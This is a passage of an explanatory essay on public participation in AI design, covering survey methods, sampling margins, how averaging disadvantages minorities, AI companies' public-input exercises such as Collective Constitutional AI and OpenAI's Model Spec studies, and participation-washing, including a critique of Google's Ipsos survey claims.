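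| Resources | What the process needs | The team described its recruitment, tools and types of expense |
| Communication | Whether information flows both ways | Mostly from respondents to researchers |
| Elicitation | How organisers draw out people's views | One questionnaire, answered once |
| Conflict resolution | How people settle disagreements | Researchers discussed the themes among themselves, without respondents |
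| Feedback | Whether participants can respond to the results | Respondents had an email address for questions but no influence on the report |
| Empowerment | What participants gain and control | No apparent direct benefit to respondents |
| Evaluation | Whether outsiders can check the work | The team planned to publish anonymised answers and details of its analysis |

The pilot did best on resources and evaluation, where the researchers could do well just by disclosing what they had done. It did worst on communication, conflict resolution, feedback and empowerment, which depend on what respondents can do. A larger budget would have improved the sample and perhaps paid for translations, but it would not have given respondents a way to dispute the team's reading of their answers.

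The researchers noted that they could have put "cross-cultural" or "across six continents" in their title to attract readers, but that their results did not justify either phrase. However, the team carried out the audit alone, so it has the same weakness as the survey. Respondents might have ranked the problems differently, for instance by caring more about the 22 minutes of typing than about the moral theory behind the questions.

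### What 44 survey papers reported

To find out whether other researchers had similar problems, Tahaei and colleagues reviewed published surveys of public views on AI. They searched conference papers in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) digital library, and the journals *AI & Society* and *AI and Ethics*, for terms related to the public, AI, opinions and surveys. The search covered January 2022 to January 2024, except for two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, which had no date limit. They excluded papers that reused old survey data, short papers without detailed methods, and surveys that aimed at neither a representative sample nor a large reach. This left 44 papers, 15 from conferences and 29 from the journals.

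The papers contained 58 mainly quantitative studies. The median sample was 607 people, and the largest had 47,951. Only nine of these studies came with qualitative work such as interviews or focus groups, which had a median of 12 participants.

Of the 44 papers, 38 did not mention testing their questions before data collection. A typical paper therefore presented the answers of several hundred people with no sign that the researchers had checked how people understood the questions. Twenty papers mentioned neither ethics approval nor informed consent, 35 did not mention payment, and 15 did not disclose who had funded the work. Five acknowledged money from private companies.

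Only six papers had an author from the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Eleven had no author from a country where the study took place. Some of these eleven papers' authors may have been born or lived there, but their current affiliations would not show it. Two of the 44 papers acknowledged a Western point of view or other limits of the authors' position.

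These figures cover only what researchers reported, which may be less than what they did. Some of the 38 teams may have tested their questions but left that out to save space. Ethics review also varies around the world, and Tahaei and colleagues warn against treating American procedures as the universal standard. Still, without this information, readers cannot tell whether a survey was done carefully.

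The review has other limits. The researchers acknowledge that their search terms may have missed papers, that their backgrounds influenced how they read the literature, and that they excluded surveys by organisations such as Pew and Gallup. More than half of the papers came from one journal, *AI & Society*. Because the review focused on surveys with representative samples or a large reach, it offers little evidence about small surveys of one affected group, where researchers may know the respondents better. It is therefore good evidence of poor reporting in academic surveys of the public, but much weaker evidence about a survey of 600 benefit claimants or one by an AI company.

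### Reflection without shared control

The pilot team was unusually reflexive by the standards of those 44 papers, but its respondents had no say over the questions, the themes the team found in their answers or the conclusions. The researchers write that, under current practice, participants have "no power to affect or control the implications of their contributions". So a paid one-time survey can meet Birhane and colleagues' requirement of reflexivity while failing their requirement of empowerment. Researchers can be reflexive on their own, but to empower respondents they have to give up some control over a decision, which they don't do when they design and interpret a survey alone.

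Reflection can still protect people who have no control. The pilot team decided not to use AI without telling respondents, which kept their answers out of a company's language model without any respondent having to ask. The team also refused to advertise the results as cross-cultural, which made readers less likely to treat 47 people as representative of Chile. These benefits depended entirely on the researchers' judgement. A team in a hurry could have decided the opposite, and the respondents would probably never have known.

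Timing also limits the benefits of reflexivity. The researchers reflected on the consequentialist wording after people had answered, so their reflection could only improve a later survey. If the agency's analysts realised after collecting 600 answers that they should have offered the option of paying claimants until a caseworker had checked the flag, they could say so in the report. But they would have to ask claimants again to find out how many would choose it.

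The people who reflect may also lack the authority to act. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed organisers whom they call "participation brokers", because the organisers turn participants' contributions into inputs for a machine learning system. A broker may understand exactly what gets lost in the conversion and still have to deliver the data on schedule. Cooper and Zafiroglu want brokers to pay attention to dissent from people whom a system affects only indirectly, which would help most where managers are willing to let a broker delay or change the project.

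Reflexivity is still necessary when control is shared. A committee of claimants could take over the questionnaire and overlook people who are too ill to attend meetings or who cannot read English well. Birhane and colleagues ask about differences in power among participants for this reason, and a committee has to answer that question as honestly as an agency does. But reflexivity alone is a poor basis for claiming that claimants participated, because they are not the ones reflecting.

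### Statements about researchers' backgrounds

Many journals now ask authors for a positionality statement, a short account of how their background and values may have influenced the research. *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* describes these statements as standard in the social sciences and increasingly common in fields close to computing. Pownall and Cordoba argue that the statements encourage researchers to consider whose perspectives they leave out, show readers choices that would otherwise be hidden, and keep researchers thinking about ethics after formal approval. They also warn that many statements only list identities, which they consider tokenistic.

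Others would abolish positionality statements. *Positionality and Its Problems* (Savolainen et al., 2023) argues that no such statement can be credible, because researchers write it from the position they are trying to describe. It adds that science reduces bias through collective scrutiny, which does not depend on anyone's biography, and that disclosing personal details undermines the norms that keep research impartial. It calls instead for transparent and rigorous methods. In *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality* (2024), Gani and Khan argue that scholars who confess their privilege in public can reinforce the hierarchies they mean to expose. The journal *Theory & Psychology* published another critique, *The Retreat to Positionality Statements*, in May 2026.

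The statement by Tahaei and colleagues suggests that the value of such statements depends on what researchers disclose. Between them, the six authors had lived in only two of the six countries they surveyed, the United Kingdom and the United States, so readers have reason to be more careful with the team's interpretation of answers from Chile or South Africa. Four of the authors worked in industry research, which matters in a paper about how companies use surveys, though the study was not part of their jobs. Readers can do less with the disclosure that three of the authors were white Europeans, because they cannot tell which decisions this affected.

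A reader who commented on Pownall and Cordoba's article similarly said that knowing who had supervised researchers' doctorates and who was funding them would tell the reader more about their perspectives than knowing their skin colour or sexual orientation. If the manager who commissioned the claimants' survey had a target for reducing fraud, that would be the most useful fact to disclose. Claimants could then judge why the questionnaire had so many questions about fraud and so few about delays.

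Savolainen and colleagues are right that people cannot see all their own blind spots, but that is also a reason to ask someone else to look. The pilot team credited its discussions with people from other countries for details it could not have learned alone, such as the two meanings of "story". A statement about the authors' backgrounds would not have revealed these details.

### Writing the questions with respondents

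Researchers can go further and involve future respondents in designing the survey. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) compared the views of AI influencers and the American public, using an interactive platform to collect people's opinions. The researchers first read earlier work on what people find difficult about giving their views on AI and which features they like in tools for doing so. They then interviewed two designers and developed the platform over several rounds with 30 members of the public.

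The researchers recruited those 30 people through Prolific, so people on a survey platform can do more than answer finished questions. The participants helped design a tool for answering the researchers' own four research questions, so they had a say in how the public gives its opinions but much less say in what the study was about.

Tahaei and colleagues suggest a sensible division of labour. Writing clear questions and answer scales takes professional skill, but affected people can help choose the topics and comment on how the questions frame them. This could change the claimants' survey considerably. Officials might ask whether the model is "accurate", meaning that it finds fraud. Claimants might want a separate question on whether it wrongly flags honest people, and another on how long a wrong flag takes to clear.

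Cost is not a strong objection. If the agency paid six claimants £20 an hour for two two-hour meetings, it would spend £480, enough to pay 96 respondents. With a fixed budget of £3,000, it would survey 504 people instead of 600. For a random sample, the margin of error would rise only from about 4.0 to 4.4 percentage points, a small loss of precision in exchange for avoiding a question that claimants misunderstand or consider irrelevant.

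The agency would have to hold the meetings before settling the topic and publish any suggestions it rejected, with reasons. Otherwise the six claimants might spend four hours improving the wording of questions they would never have asked. Even if the agency did both, the claimants would still need its agreement to include a question about switching the model off.

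## Who is heard and how answers become design decisions

Suppose the benefits agency agrees to ask claimants whether it should switch the fraud model off. It still has to choose which claimants to ask, turn hundreds of answers into one result, and decide what that result will change. A group of claimants can lose its influence at any of these steps, even if the questions are fair.

### Reach and recruitment

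The main argument for surveys is that they reach people who would never come to a workshop. A claimant who works nights can answer 15 minutes of questions on her phone during a break, without speaking in front of strangers. Surveys can also cover far more options than a meeting can. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports public support for 79 economic policies, from wage insurance to a US sovereign wealth fund. CSAIP also gave respondents arguments for and against, so a large survey need not rely on uninformed reactions.

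Small groups can discuss a problem in more depth, but organisers often pick their members by hand. In the 37 AI projects that Kim and colleagues studied, project researchers usually recruited participants themselves, mostly through organisations such as nonprofits. They most often recruited people who would use the system or create its data. Some teams left out people less directly connected to the system. One team that was building a tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients.

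Researchers have good reasons to work through organisations. A local charity may already have people's trust in a neighbourhood where a university may have a poor reputation. Approaching strangers often fails. One of the five people interviewed by Kim et al. described a colleague who had emailed dozens of nonprofits without starting any collaborations. All five relied heavily on personal networks, although one warned that researchers who do so keep hearing from "the same people with the same interests".

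Kim and colleagues found their interviewees in a similar way. They contacted ten researchers they knew to have experience with participatory AI, interviewed the five who agreed, and acknowledged that their own networks had biased the selection. Their study is good evidence of how researchers recruit, but because they did not interview any community groups, it can't show whether the people those researchers recruited spoke for anyone else.

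A survey can avoid hand-picking participants if the agency draws names at random from its own records. A claimant whom no charity has ever met is then as likely to be invited as the chair of a claimants' association. A Prolific sample lacks this advantage because only people who have joined the platform can answer. The agency can also publish how many people it invited and how many replied. Many of the 37 projects documented their recruitment too poorly for Kim and colleagues to classify it, and researchers rarely wrote about the people who had declined to take part.

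Even when the agency invites claimants at random, those who reply may not be representative. If it writes to 3,000 claimants and 600 reply, the other 2,400 may include people who are too ill to answer or who are frightened by a letter about fraud. A charity that visits claimants at home might hear from more of these people. The agency would learn more by using both methods than by debating which is more representative.

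A project can also reach many people and give them control. Kim and colleagues describe a campaign in which workers crowdsourced data on how algorithmically set wages affected their working conditions. Each person's contribution may have been small, but the workers led the campaign and used the data for their own purposes.

### The margin of error for a small group

With a random sample of 600 claimants, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If half of the respondents call the model's error rate unacceptable, the figure for all claimants is probably between 46% and 54%. The formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is largest when p is one half.

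The same survey is much less precise about small groups. Suppose the model has wrongly flagged 5% of claimants. A random sample of 600 would include about 30 of them, and the margin of error for that group would be about 18 points. If half of the 30 call the error rate unacceptable, the true figure for all wrongly flagged claimants could be from 32% to 68%. The agency would have a fairly accurate picture of what claimants overall think, but would learn very little about the views of those its mistakes have already harmed.

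To reduce the margin of error for wrongly flagged claimants to 4 points, the agency would need responses from 600 of them. A random sample would need about 12,000 respondents to include that many, which would cost £60,000 in fees at £5 each. It would be much cheaper to deliberately invite more wrongly flagged claimants, whom the agency can identify because it knows whose flags it later withdrew. It would then weight the answers so that this group still counts for 5% of the overall result.

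| How the agency divides 600 places | Margin for wrongly flagged claimants | Margin for all claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 30 wrongly flagged, 570 others | 17.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 wrongly flagged, 500 others | 9.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 300 wrongly flagged, 300 others | 5.7 points | 5.4 points |

The second row shows a good trade-off. The agency nearly halves the margin of error for the people most at risk and loses only 0.2 points of overall precision. A survey about wrong flags would be hard to defend if it did not do something like this.

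These margins cover only chance variation in who is sampled, not the effects of people not replying or of question wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of what Americans think about AI. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the exact percentages depend partly on the answer options, because fewer people report a positive view when a survey offers a middle answer. In a recent Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

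Surveys therefore measure the direction of opinion more reliably than exact shares. An agency can use one to learn whether claimants worry more about wrong flags than about slow letters. But if the agency has promised to suspend the model when more than half object, a survey in which 51% object is not reliable enough to show whether that threshold has been passed.

### What averaging does to a minority

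After collecting the answers, the agency has to combine them. Suppose claimants choose a number from 0 to 100, where 0 means never delaying a payment to check for fraud and 100 means checking as strictly as possible. Three quarters of them want 70 and one quarter want 30. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60.

The result is a compromise that suits the minority better than a simple vote between 70 and 30, which it would lose. But people who know that the agency will take the average have a reason to exaggerate. The minority can answer 0 instead of 30, which lowers the average to 52.5 if the majority answers honestly. The majority can respond by answering about 93.3, which raises the average to 0.75 × 93.3 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 70, the number it wanted. The minority cannot lower the average again because the scale stops at 0.

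Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a similar problem in a more complicated kind of average. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people around the world judged dilemmas about self-driving cars, such as whether a car should hit a barrier and kill its young passengers or run over two elderly pedestrians. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed using the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to features of the outcomes, then averaging everyone's weights. A car facing a dilemma could multiply the features of each outcome by the average weights, add up the results and choose the outcome with the higher score.

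Doubling all of a person's weights would not change any of their choices, because only the relative sizes matter. One can therefore picture each person's weights as an arrow and ignore its length. The wider the angle between two people's arrows, the more often they disagree. Feffer and colleagues studied a simple population with a majority and a minority, in which everyone within a group has the same weights. In their model, the share of cases that the groups dispute is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. For a minority of 25%, honest answers lead to these results:

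| Angle between the two groups | Cases they dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 23% |
| 90° | 50% | 20% |
| 120° | 67% | 16% |
| 150° | 83% | 9% |

The minority always wins less than its 25% share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. Opposing weights partly cancel out, so the average mostly reflects the majority's preferences. This kind of averaging is therefore worst for a minority with unusual needs.

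Dishonest answers make things worse for the minority. Feffer and colleagues show that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average to its own true preferences. Sometimes the two groups never settle on fixed answers, because each always has a reason to change its answer again. Whenever they do settle, the majority wins every dispute.

This second finding matters less for a paid survey than the first. In the model, each group acts as a single player who knows how the other will answer, but the agency's 600 claimants don't know one another, and most would have no idea how the agency planned to combine their answers. The first finding applies even when everyone answers honestly, though it rests on a simplified model in which every kind of dilemma is equally likely and members of a group never disagree. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem would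 persist in a more realistic population, but they don't measure how large it would be.

Other ways of combining answers also have drawbacks. If the agency used the median, the middle answer when all are ranked, nobody would gain by exaggerating. But the median in the worked case is 70, so the minority would get nothing even if everyone answered honestly. The agency could also adopt the answer of one respondent picked at random. The minority would then have a fair 25% chance of getting 30, but few people would accept a fraud policy chosen by lottery. Feffer and colleagues would rather give disadvantaged groups an effective voice and help people deliberate, which is harder with 600 people who never meet.

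As a simpler first step, the agency could publish the two groups' answers separately. An average of 60 suggests moderate agreement around a number nobody chose. Reporting that a quarter of claimants want far fewer checks gives officials a reason to find out who those claimants are and whether the model flags them more often than others.

The Moral Machine team, which included Bonnefon and Rahwan, who also worked on the study of welfare claimants, similarly argued that policymakers should know what the public thinks about such dilemmas but need not program cars according to a poll. They thought experts may overrule the public but should expect to explain why. CSAIP treats its polling the same way and does not simply endorse the policies with the most support.

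This answers the objection about minorities well, since an official who sees the separate answers can protect a group that an average would override. It doesn't justify putting the average weights directly into a car. It also weakens the case for calling the survey meaningful participation, because officials who are only informed by the answers can use their discretion to ignore everyone as well as to protect a minority.

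### Asking the same people again

Anyone who relies on a one-time survey also assumes that people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking who should receive a kidney when only one is available. They recruited 30 people on Prolific for a first study and 82 for a second, and asked them to complete up to ten sessions over two weeks.

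Each session had 60 pairs of fictional patients. In the first study, the patients differed in the years of life they stood to gain, how many children depended on them, how much they had drunk before their diagnosis and whether they had committed serious crimes. The second study used other features, such as time on the waiting list and obesity. Six pairs came up in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients or their features in these pairs so that people would be less likely to recognise them and repeat their earlier answers.

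Three of the six repeated pairs were easy, with more than 90% of participants choosing the same patient. The other three were controversial. For each pair, the researchers counted how often each participant went against their own more frequent choice. In the second study, people were consistent at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, but 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. Across both studies, about 10% to 18% of answers to controversial pairs went against the person's usual choice.

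Participants changed their answers more often on pairs that they found difficult or took longer to decide. Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these changes, because the researchers threw out every session in which someone failed an attention check, and careless people would also have been inconsistent on the easy pairs. Many people seem to have had no settled view on the hardest questions, which are also the ones on which a developer most needs guidance.

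The study measured changes in individuals' answers, not in the overall result. The total stays the same if equal numbers of people switch in each direction, but random switching can pull it towards an even split. Suppose 70% of claimants usually consider the model's error rate unacceptable, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. The survey would then find that about 64% consider it unacceptable (0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14). It would understate the majority, although in this case the agency would still draw the right conclusion.

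Unstable answers do more damage when a developer models each person's values separately, because other people's answers can't balance the errors. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions. The agency could check for this problem by asking 100 of the 600 claimants the main questions again two weeks later. At £5 each, that would add £500 to the fees.

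### Stakeholders who voted through models

One project dealt with unsettled views by letting people revise them. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues set out to help 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, decide where to send donated food. Shops with surplus food call the nonprofit, its staff choose an organisation to receive the food, and volunteers deliver it. Staff often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. A fairer distribution could mean longer drives for volunteers, so the nonprofit had to decide how much extra driving to accept.

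The researchers spent a year with 23 participants: staff, volunteers, donors and people from recipient organisations. Participants first compared pairs of recipients that differed in factors such as poverty and distance, and a computer inferred from their choices how much weight each person gave each factor. They could then write their own scoring rules, and answer new comparisons if their views had changed. Finally, each participant saw the model inferred from their choices and the one based on their rules, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs.

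These models vote on the participants' behalf whenever a donation comes in. Each model ranks all the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda count. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose one model ranks a shelter first, a pantry second and a school third, while another ranks the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. The pantry wins with three points, ahead of the shelter with two and the school with one. Feffer and colleagues caution that the Borda count does not necessarily prevent strategic voting.

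When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants trusted it and considered it fair. They had much more influence than people who answer a typical survey, because their models produced the ranking without anyone having to interpret their opinions first.

But they did not control the whole decision. The researchers had chosen the voting method, and they had selected the factors based on what stakeholders told them in an earlier study. The system gave the nonprofit's staff recommendations with explanations, and the staff would still make the final match.

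The project also shows how a small group can leave out the people with the most at stake. Lee and colleagues included no one who depended on the donated food, explaining that these people rarely knew how the deliveries worked and that the nonprofit did not have their contact details. Staff from the recipient organisations represented them instead. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered questions about their background had at least a bachelor's degree. Eight of the 23 left before the final individual session because their schedules or jobs had changed. Participants received $10 an hour and far more attention than survey respondents do, but a questionnaire at the food pantries would have reached people whom the workshops missed.

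### Choosing between 16,352 models

A much shorter exercise let the public vote on technical choices that developers usually make alone. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) used the example of a model that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health coverage. An agency might use such a model to decide where to run information campaigns, so a wrong prediction could leave people out.

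Building the model involves four choices: which racial groups' data to include, whether to use race and sex as inputs, how to process income, and whether to prefer a simple or more complex model. These choices allow 16,352 different models. The researchers added four questions about how to test the result, such as what kind of error matters most for fairness. They explained every choice in plain language, and for each description, fewer than 10% of participants reported that they didn't understand it.

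The 517 participants were unpaid volunteers, mostly visitors to a music website who had come to guess which songs AI had made. They were not a representative sample, and many skipped the questions about the model. The researchers built all 16,352 models and compared their accuracy and fairness. The most popular model among those who answered was close to the best available combinations, where improving either accuracy or fairness means giving up some of the other. Participants also preferred to test the model on everyone's data and to compare all racial groups separately. By contrast, an earlier review found that 53 of 59 studies that used a well-known crime dataset had simplified race to two groups.

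Some popular choices were poor ones. About half of the participants wanted to keep data from every racial group, but the second most popular option was to use data only from people who identify as White. Simson and colleagues suspect that their introduction to the question may have influenced this. Participants split almost evenly on which type of error to prioritise, so the researchers continued to examine both.

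The health model was hypothetical, so the exercise changed no system in use. The researchers wrote the options and decided how to count the votes. Still, the exercise weakens the common objection that ordinary people cannot contribute to technical decisions in a short questionnaire. Simson and colleagues also propose a modest way to share power, in which public input could rule out certain options and developers would then choose among the rest.

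### Public input at AI companies

The largest AI companies have asked the public about models that people use. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic uses the term "constitution" for a written list of principles that it trains a model to follow. The organisers favoured statements with support across opinion groups, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting constitution.

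Unlike averaging, this method drops divisive statements, so neither a majority nor a minority can obtain a rule that the other group opposes. Anthropic reported that the experimental model showed less social bias than a similar model trained on the company's own principles, and performed about as well on language and mathematics tests. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research on respect for disability rights. The public's votes had therefore influenced a commercial product. But Anthropic decided which principle to adopt, and the voters could not add the others.

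OpenAI has run a longer series of exercises on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In the exercise OpenAI published that August, about a third of the participants lived in the United States, and each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree.

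The participants ranked chatbot answers but never reviewed the Model Spec. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of one of its AI models, which ranked the same answers according to the document. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. It shows that people agreed with one model's reading of the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might have read them differently. The company had also trained that model on data about human preferences, so the model may have tended to give popular answers whatever the document said. Agreement on individual answers also does not show that people would accept the general rule behind them. For example, a participant might like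 a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if someone sent out a million such messages.

OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the answers and drafted proposals, and an AI model did the same automatically. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Internal reviewers weighed the proposals against OpenAI's safety policy, practical limits and changes it had already planned. OpenAI writes that it is less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules, so the public has the least influence on the most important parts of the document.

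There were good reasons not to adopt every proposal, since reviewers could consider risks that participants had not seen, such as mass manipulation. But the company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it lists this among the study's limitations. It probably could have asked them, since 685 of the original participants returned for a follow-up study at OpenAI (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*).

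*CoVal* is a dataset of the reasons behind people's rankings. Participants in the first study had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could write their own. After removing unclear entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They published a full version, which keeps the disagreements, and a core version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

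The two versions show how a minority view can disappear in a summary. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes one criterion that the chatbot avoid moral or religious commentary and another that it include relevant Islamic context. Neither appears in the core version, whose criteria are a neutral tone, factual evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Someone who read only the core version would not know that participants disagreed about religion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they released the full data so that others could combine it differently.

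The follow-up tested whether the criteria predicted which new answers people would prefer. The 685 returning participants and 297 new ones ranked rewritten answers to 140 of the prompts. Participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's overall order about 75% of the time, so they predict the group's preferences better than an individual's. OpenAI presents the dataset as a way to measure how far models depart from people's wishes, and reports no change to a model because of it.

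OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback of this kind as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". Participants in the company's exercises have had influence, since some of its rules changed after they answered. This is weaker than control, because they could not require OpenAI to adopt a change and could not appeal if it declined.

The agency's claimants would be in the same position after an ordinary survey, however well the agency sampled them and combined their answers. Claimants would gain some control if the agency applied Simson and colleagues' idea and announced beforehand that it would drop any version of the model that more than 60% of respondents called unacceptable. Officials would still choose among the remaining versions but could not bring back one that respondents had ruled out.

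## When consultation is tokenistic and when it is still worth having

If an agency is free to ignore every answer to a survey, it can also run the survey after it has made up its mind. Suppose the benefits agency signs a five-year contract for its fraud model in January and surveys 600 claimants in March. When asked whether technology should help to catch people who cheat the benefits system, 72% say yes, and 55% say the rate at which the model wrongly flags people is unacceptable. In April the agency announces that claimants took part in shaping the model and that 72% support using technology against fraud, but it doesn't mention the objections to the error rate.

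Although the 72% figure is accurate and every respondent got £5, the survey could not have changed the decision. Its only effect is to make the decision look better. If a claimant later complains about the model, for example, the agency can reply that it surveyed people like her.

Sloane and colleagues report that when cities require participation workshops before approving a building project, experts sometimes hold the workshops without considering what people recommend. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, cite earlier research which found that designers have often made the main decisions before they meet the public, so the meetings mainly make the system easier to introduce. Tahaei and colleagues point out that researchers can use, report or disregard any part of their results.

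A survey makes selective reporting easier than a meeting does. The residents at Arnstein's meeting in New Haven could object in front of their neighbours. Survey respondents don't see one another's answers, so none of the 600 claimants would know that most of the others also objected to the error rate.

### Participation-washing, pseudo-participation and co-optation

Critics use several terms for misused participation, and the problems they describe have different remedies. Participation-washing mainly concerns what organisers claim. Sloane and colleagues warned machine learning researchers against it in 2020, citing international development, where powerful agencies had manufactured the consent of local communities. Birhane and colleagues use the term for efforts that organisers wrongly present as participation, carry out weakly, or use to put participants' voices behind aims already set.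 Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed AI company staff for *Going public* (2023) and heard of such a case. An employee of a large company summed up its earlier efforts as talking to "some Black people", hearing that everything was fine, and concluding that the company was being fair.

Delgado and colleagues report that critics use the term "pseudo-participation" for design processes in which people only select or evaluate options that someone else has defined. San Francisco's school rankings fit this description. Bondre, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, gives an example of what a fixed list of options can miss. In Danish job centres, data scientists assumed that they would build algorithms to profile individuals, but caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within their own organisation. The data scientists would not have learned this by asking the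 caseworkers to rank three profiling algorithms.

Co-optation means taking over participation or its results for one's own ends, even if the participation was genuine. Birhane and colleagues trace the practice to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, when administrators enforced their rules through local chiefs and used the chiefs' authority to make colonial rule seem legitimate. They worry that companies could profit from Masakhane's work, which would be a modern example but is still hypothetical. They also quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" but ends with "they profit".

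The agency could stop participation-washing by correcting its press release. To avoid pseudo-participation, it would have to let claimants add their own options. Preventing co-optation is harder, because claimants would need some control over what others do with their answers years later. An organisation can also do one of these without the others. For example, a closed questionnaire that the agency honestly describes as an opinion poll is pseudo-participation, but it isn't participation-washing because it doesn't mislead anyone.

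### AI companies in 2022 and since

Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to know what AI companies were doing about participation. They sent 47 personal invitations and interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were outside experts. The interviewees thought participation was good for society, and some thought it was good for business. But most could name methods they had heard of more easily than methods they had used. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally experts rather than members of the public.

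They described several obstacles:

- Participation took time and money, and many staff had no training in it. One interviewee thought that making language models truthful was a higher priority.
- Nobody was clearly responsible for it, and companies did not reward the people who took it on.
- Many staff worried about exploiting participants, and some felt unable to do deeper work properly.
- Companies had little reason to publish what they did, because their methods might be commercially valuable and publicity could hurt their reputation.
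- General-purpose models gave people nothing specific to discuss. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to talk about the benefits and harms of AI models, but the exercise lacked focus and the company did not find it useful.

One interviewee had satisfactory funding but felt pressure to produce the results the company wanted. On one project, the interviewee was told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation at these companies was piecemeal, gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect.

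Twelve interviews cannot represent an industry, and the sample leaned towards people who already cared about participation. They should have known about any serious projects at their companies, so it is significant that they described so few, though some may have kept quiet for commercial reasons. Groves and colleagues also judged surveys more harshly than Arnstein did, placing surveys in the nonparticipation category of her ladder.

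The finding about secrecy is now partly out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both published how they gathered public input. The finding about power has held up better, because both companies kept the power to make the final decision.

Sharing power with participants seems uncommon in academic work too, even though academics have no shareholders. Lupetti and colleagues searched a major computing library for papers published between January 2019 and July 2025 that mentioned participatory AI and had both "design" and "justice" in the abstract. They found 202 and kept 26 after screening. In ten of the 26, researchers and participants mainly exchanged information. Five described or argued for a partnership with shared power. In one of these, researchers in San Diego sat on the steering committee of a community coalition trying to influence the city's smart streetlights, while community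 members contributed to the research.

Lupetti and colleagues conclude that justice-oriented participation is still more an ambition than a reality, partly because many of the papers they reviewed offer theory instead of a project with participants. Five partnerships out of 26 is a low number, since their search favoured researchers who care about sharing power. But 18 of the papers focused on defining the problem, when people can still decide not to build anything. The review covers only research papers, so it can't show whether companies have changed.

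### What Google claimed about its survey

Tahaei and colleagues accuse Google of using a large survey to glorify "public optimism about AI". The polling company Ipsos interviewed about 17,000 adults in 17 countries for Google in October and November 2023. In the foreword to Google and Ipsos' *Our life with AI* (2024), Google wrote that "the results are clear" and that people across the globe see "immense promise and opportunity" in AI. Readers can check these claims against the detailed results that Ipsos (2024) published for each country.

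One question asked whether people were more excited about AI's possibilities or more concerned about its risks.

| Respondents | More excited | More concerned |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 countries | 50% | 50% |
| Brazil, India, Mexico, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates (average) | 63% | 37% |
| The other 12 countries (average) | 44% | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 41% | 59% |
| United States | 33% | 65% |

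Concern was more common than excitement in nine of the 17 countries. The five countries with the most excitement were also the five whose samples represented only people who are online, so the results may overstate excitement there. Across all countries, 63% chose one of the two middle answers, which combined excitement with concern, and 16% were excited without reservation.

Google's text omits the even split, though it includes some less flattering figures, such as the 33% of Americans who were excited and the 61% of people without recent experience of AI who were concerned. Other survey answers also support the claim about promise. For example, 70% thought that society as a whole would benefit from AI in 25 years. The foreword is not false, because people can expect benefits and still worry more about the risks. But "the results are clear" poorly describes a public that divided evenly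 on the most direct question about its feelings.

Two of Google's other conclusions go further than the data. Google wrote that using AI contributes to greater excitement, because 68% of recent users were excited, compared with 38% of the rest. Respondents answered the survey only once, so it is equally possible that excited people were more likely to try AI. Google also reported a "strong desire for public-private partnership", because 78% agreed that governments and technology companies should oversee AI together. But people could agree with that and still prefer, say, an independent regulator with power over the companies.

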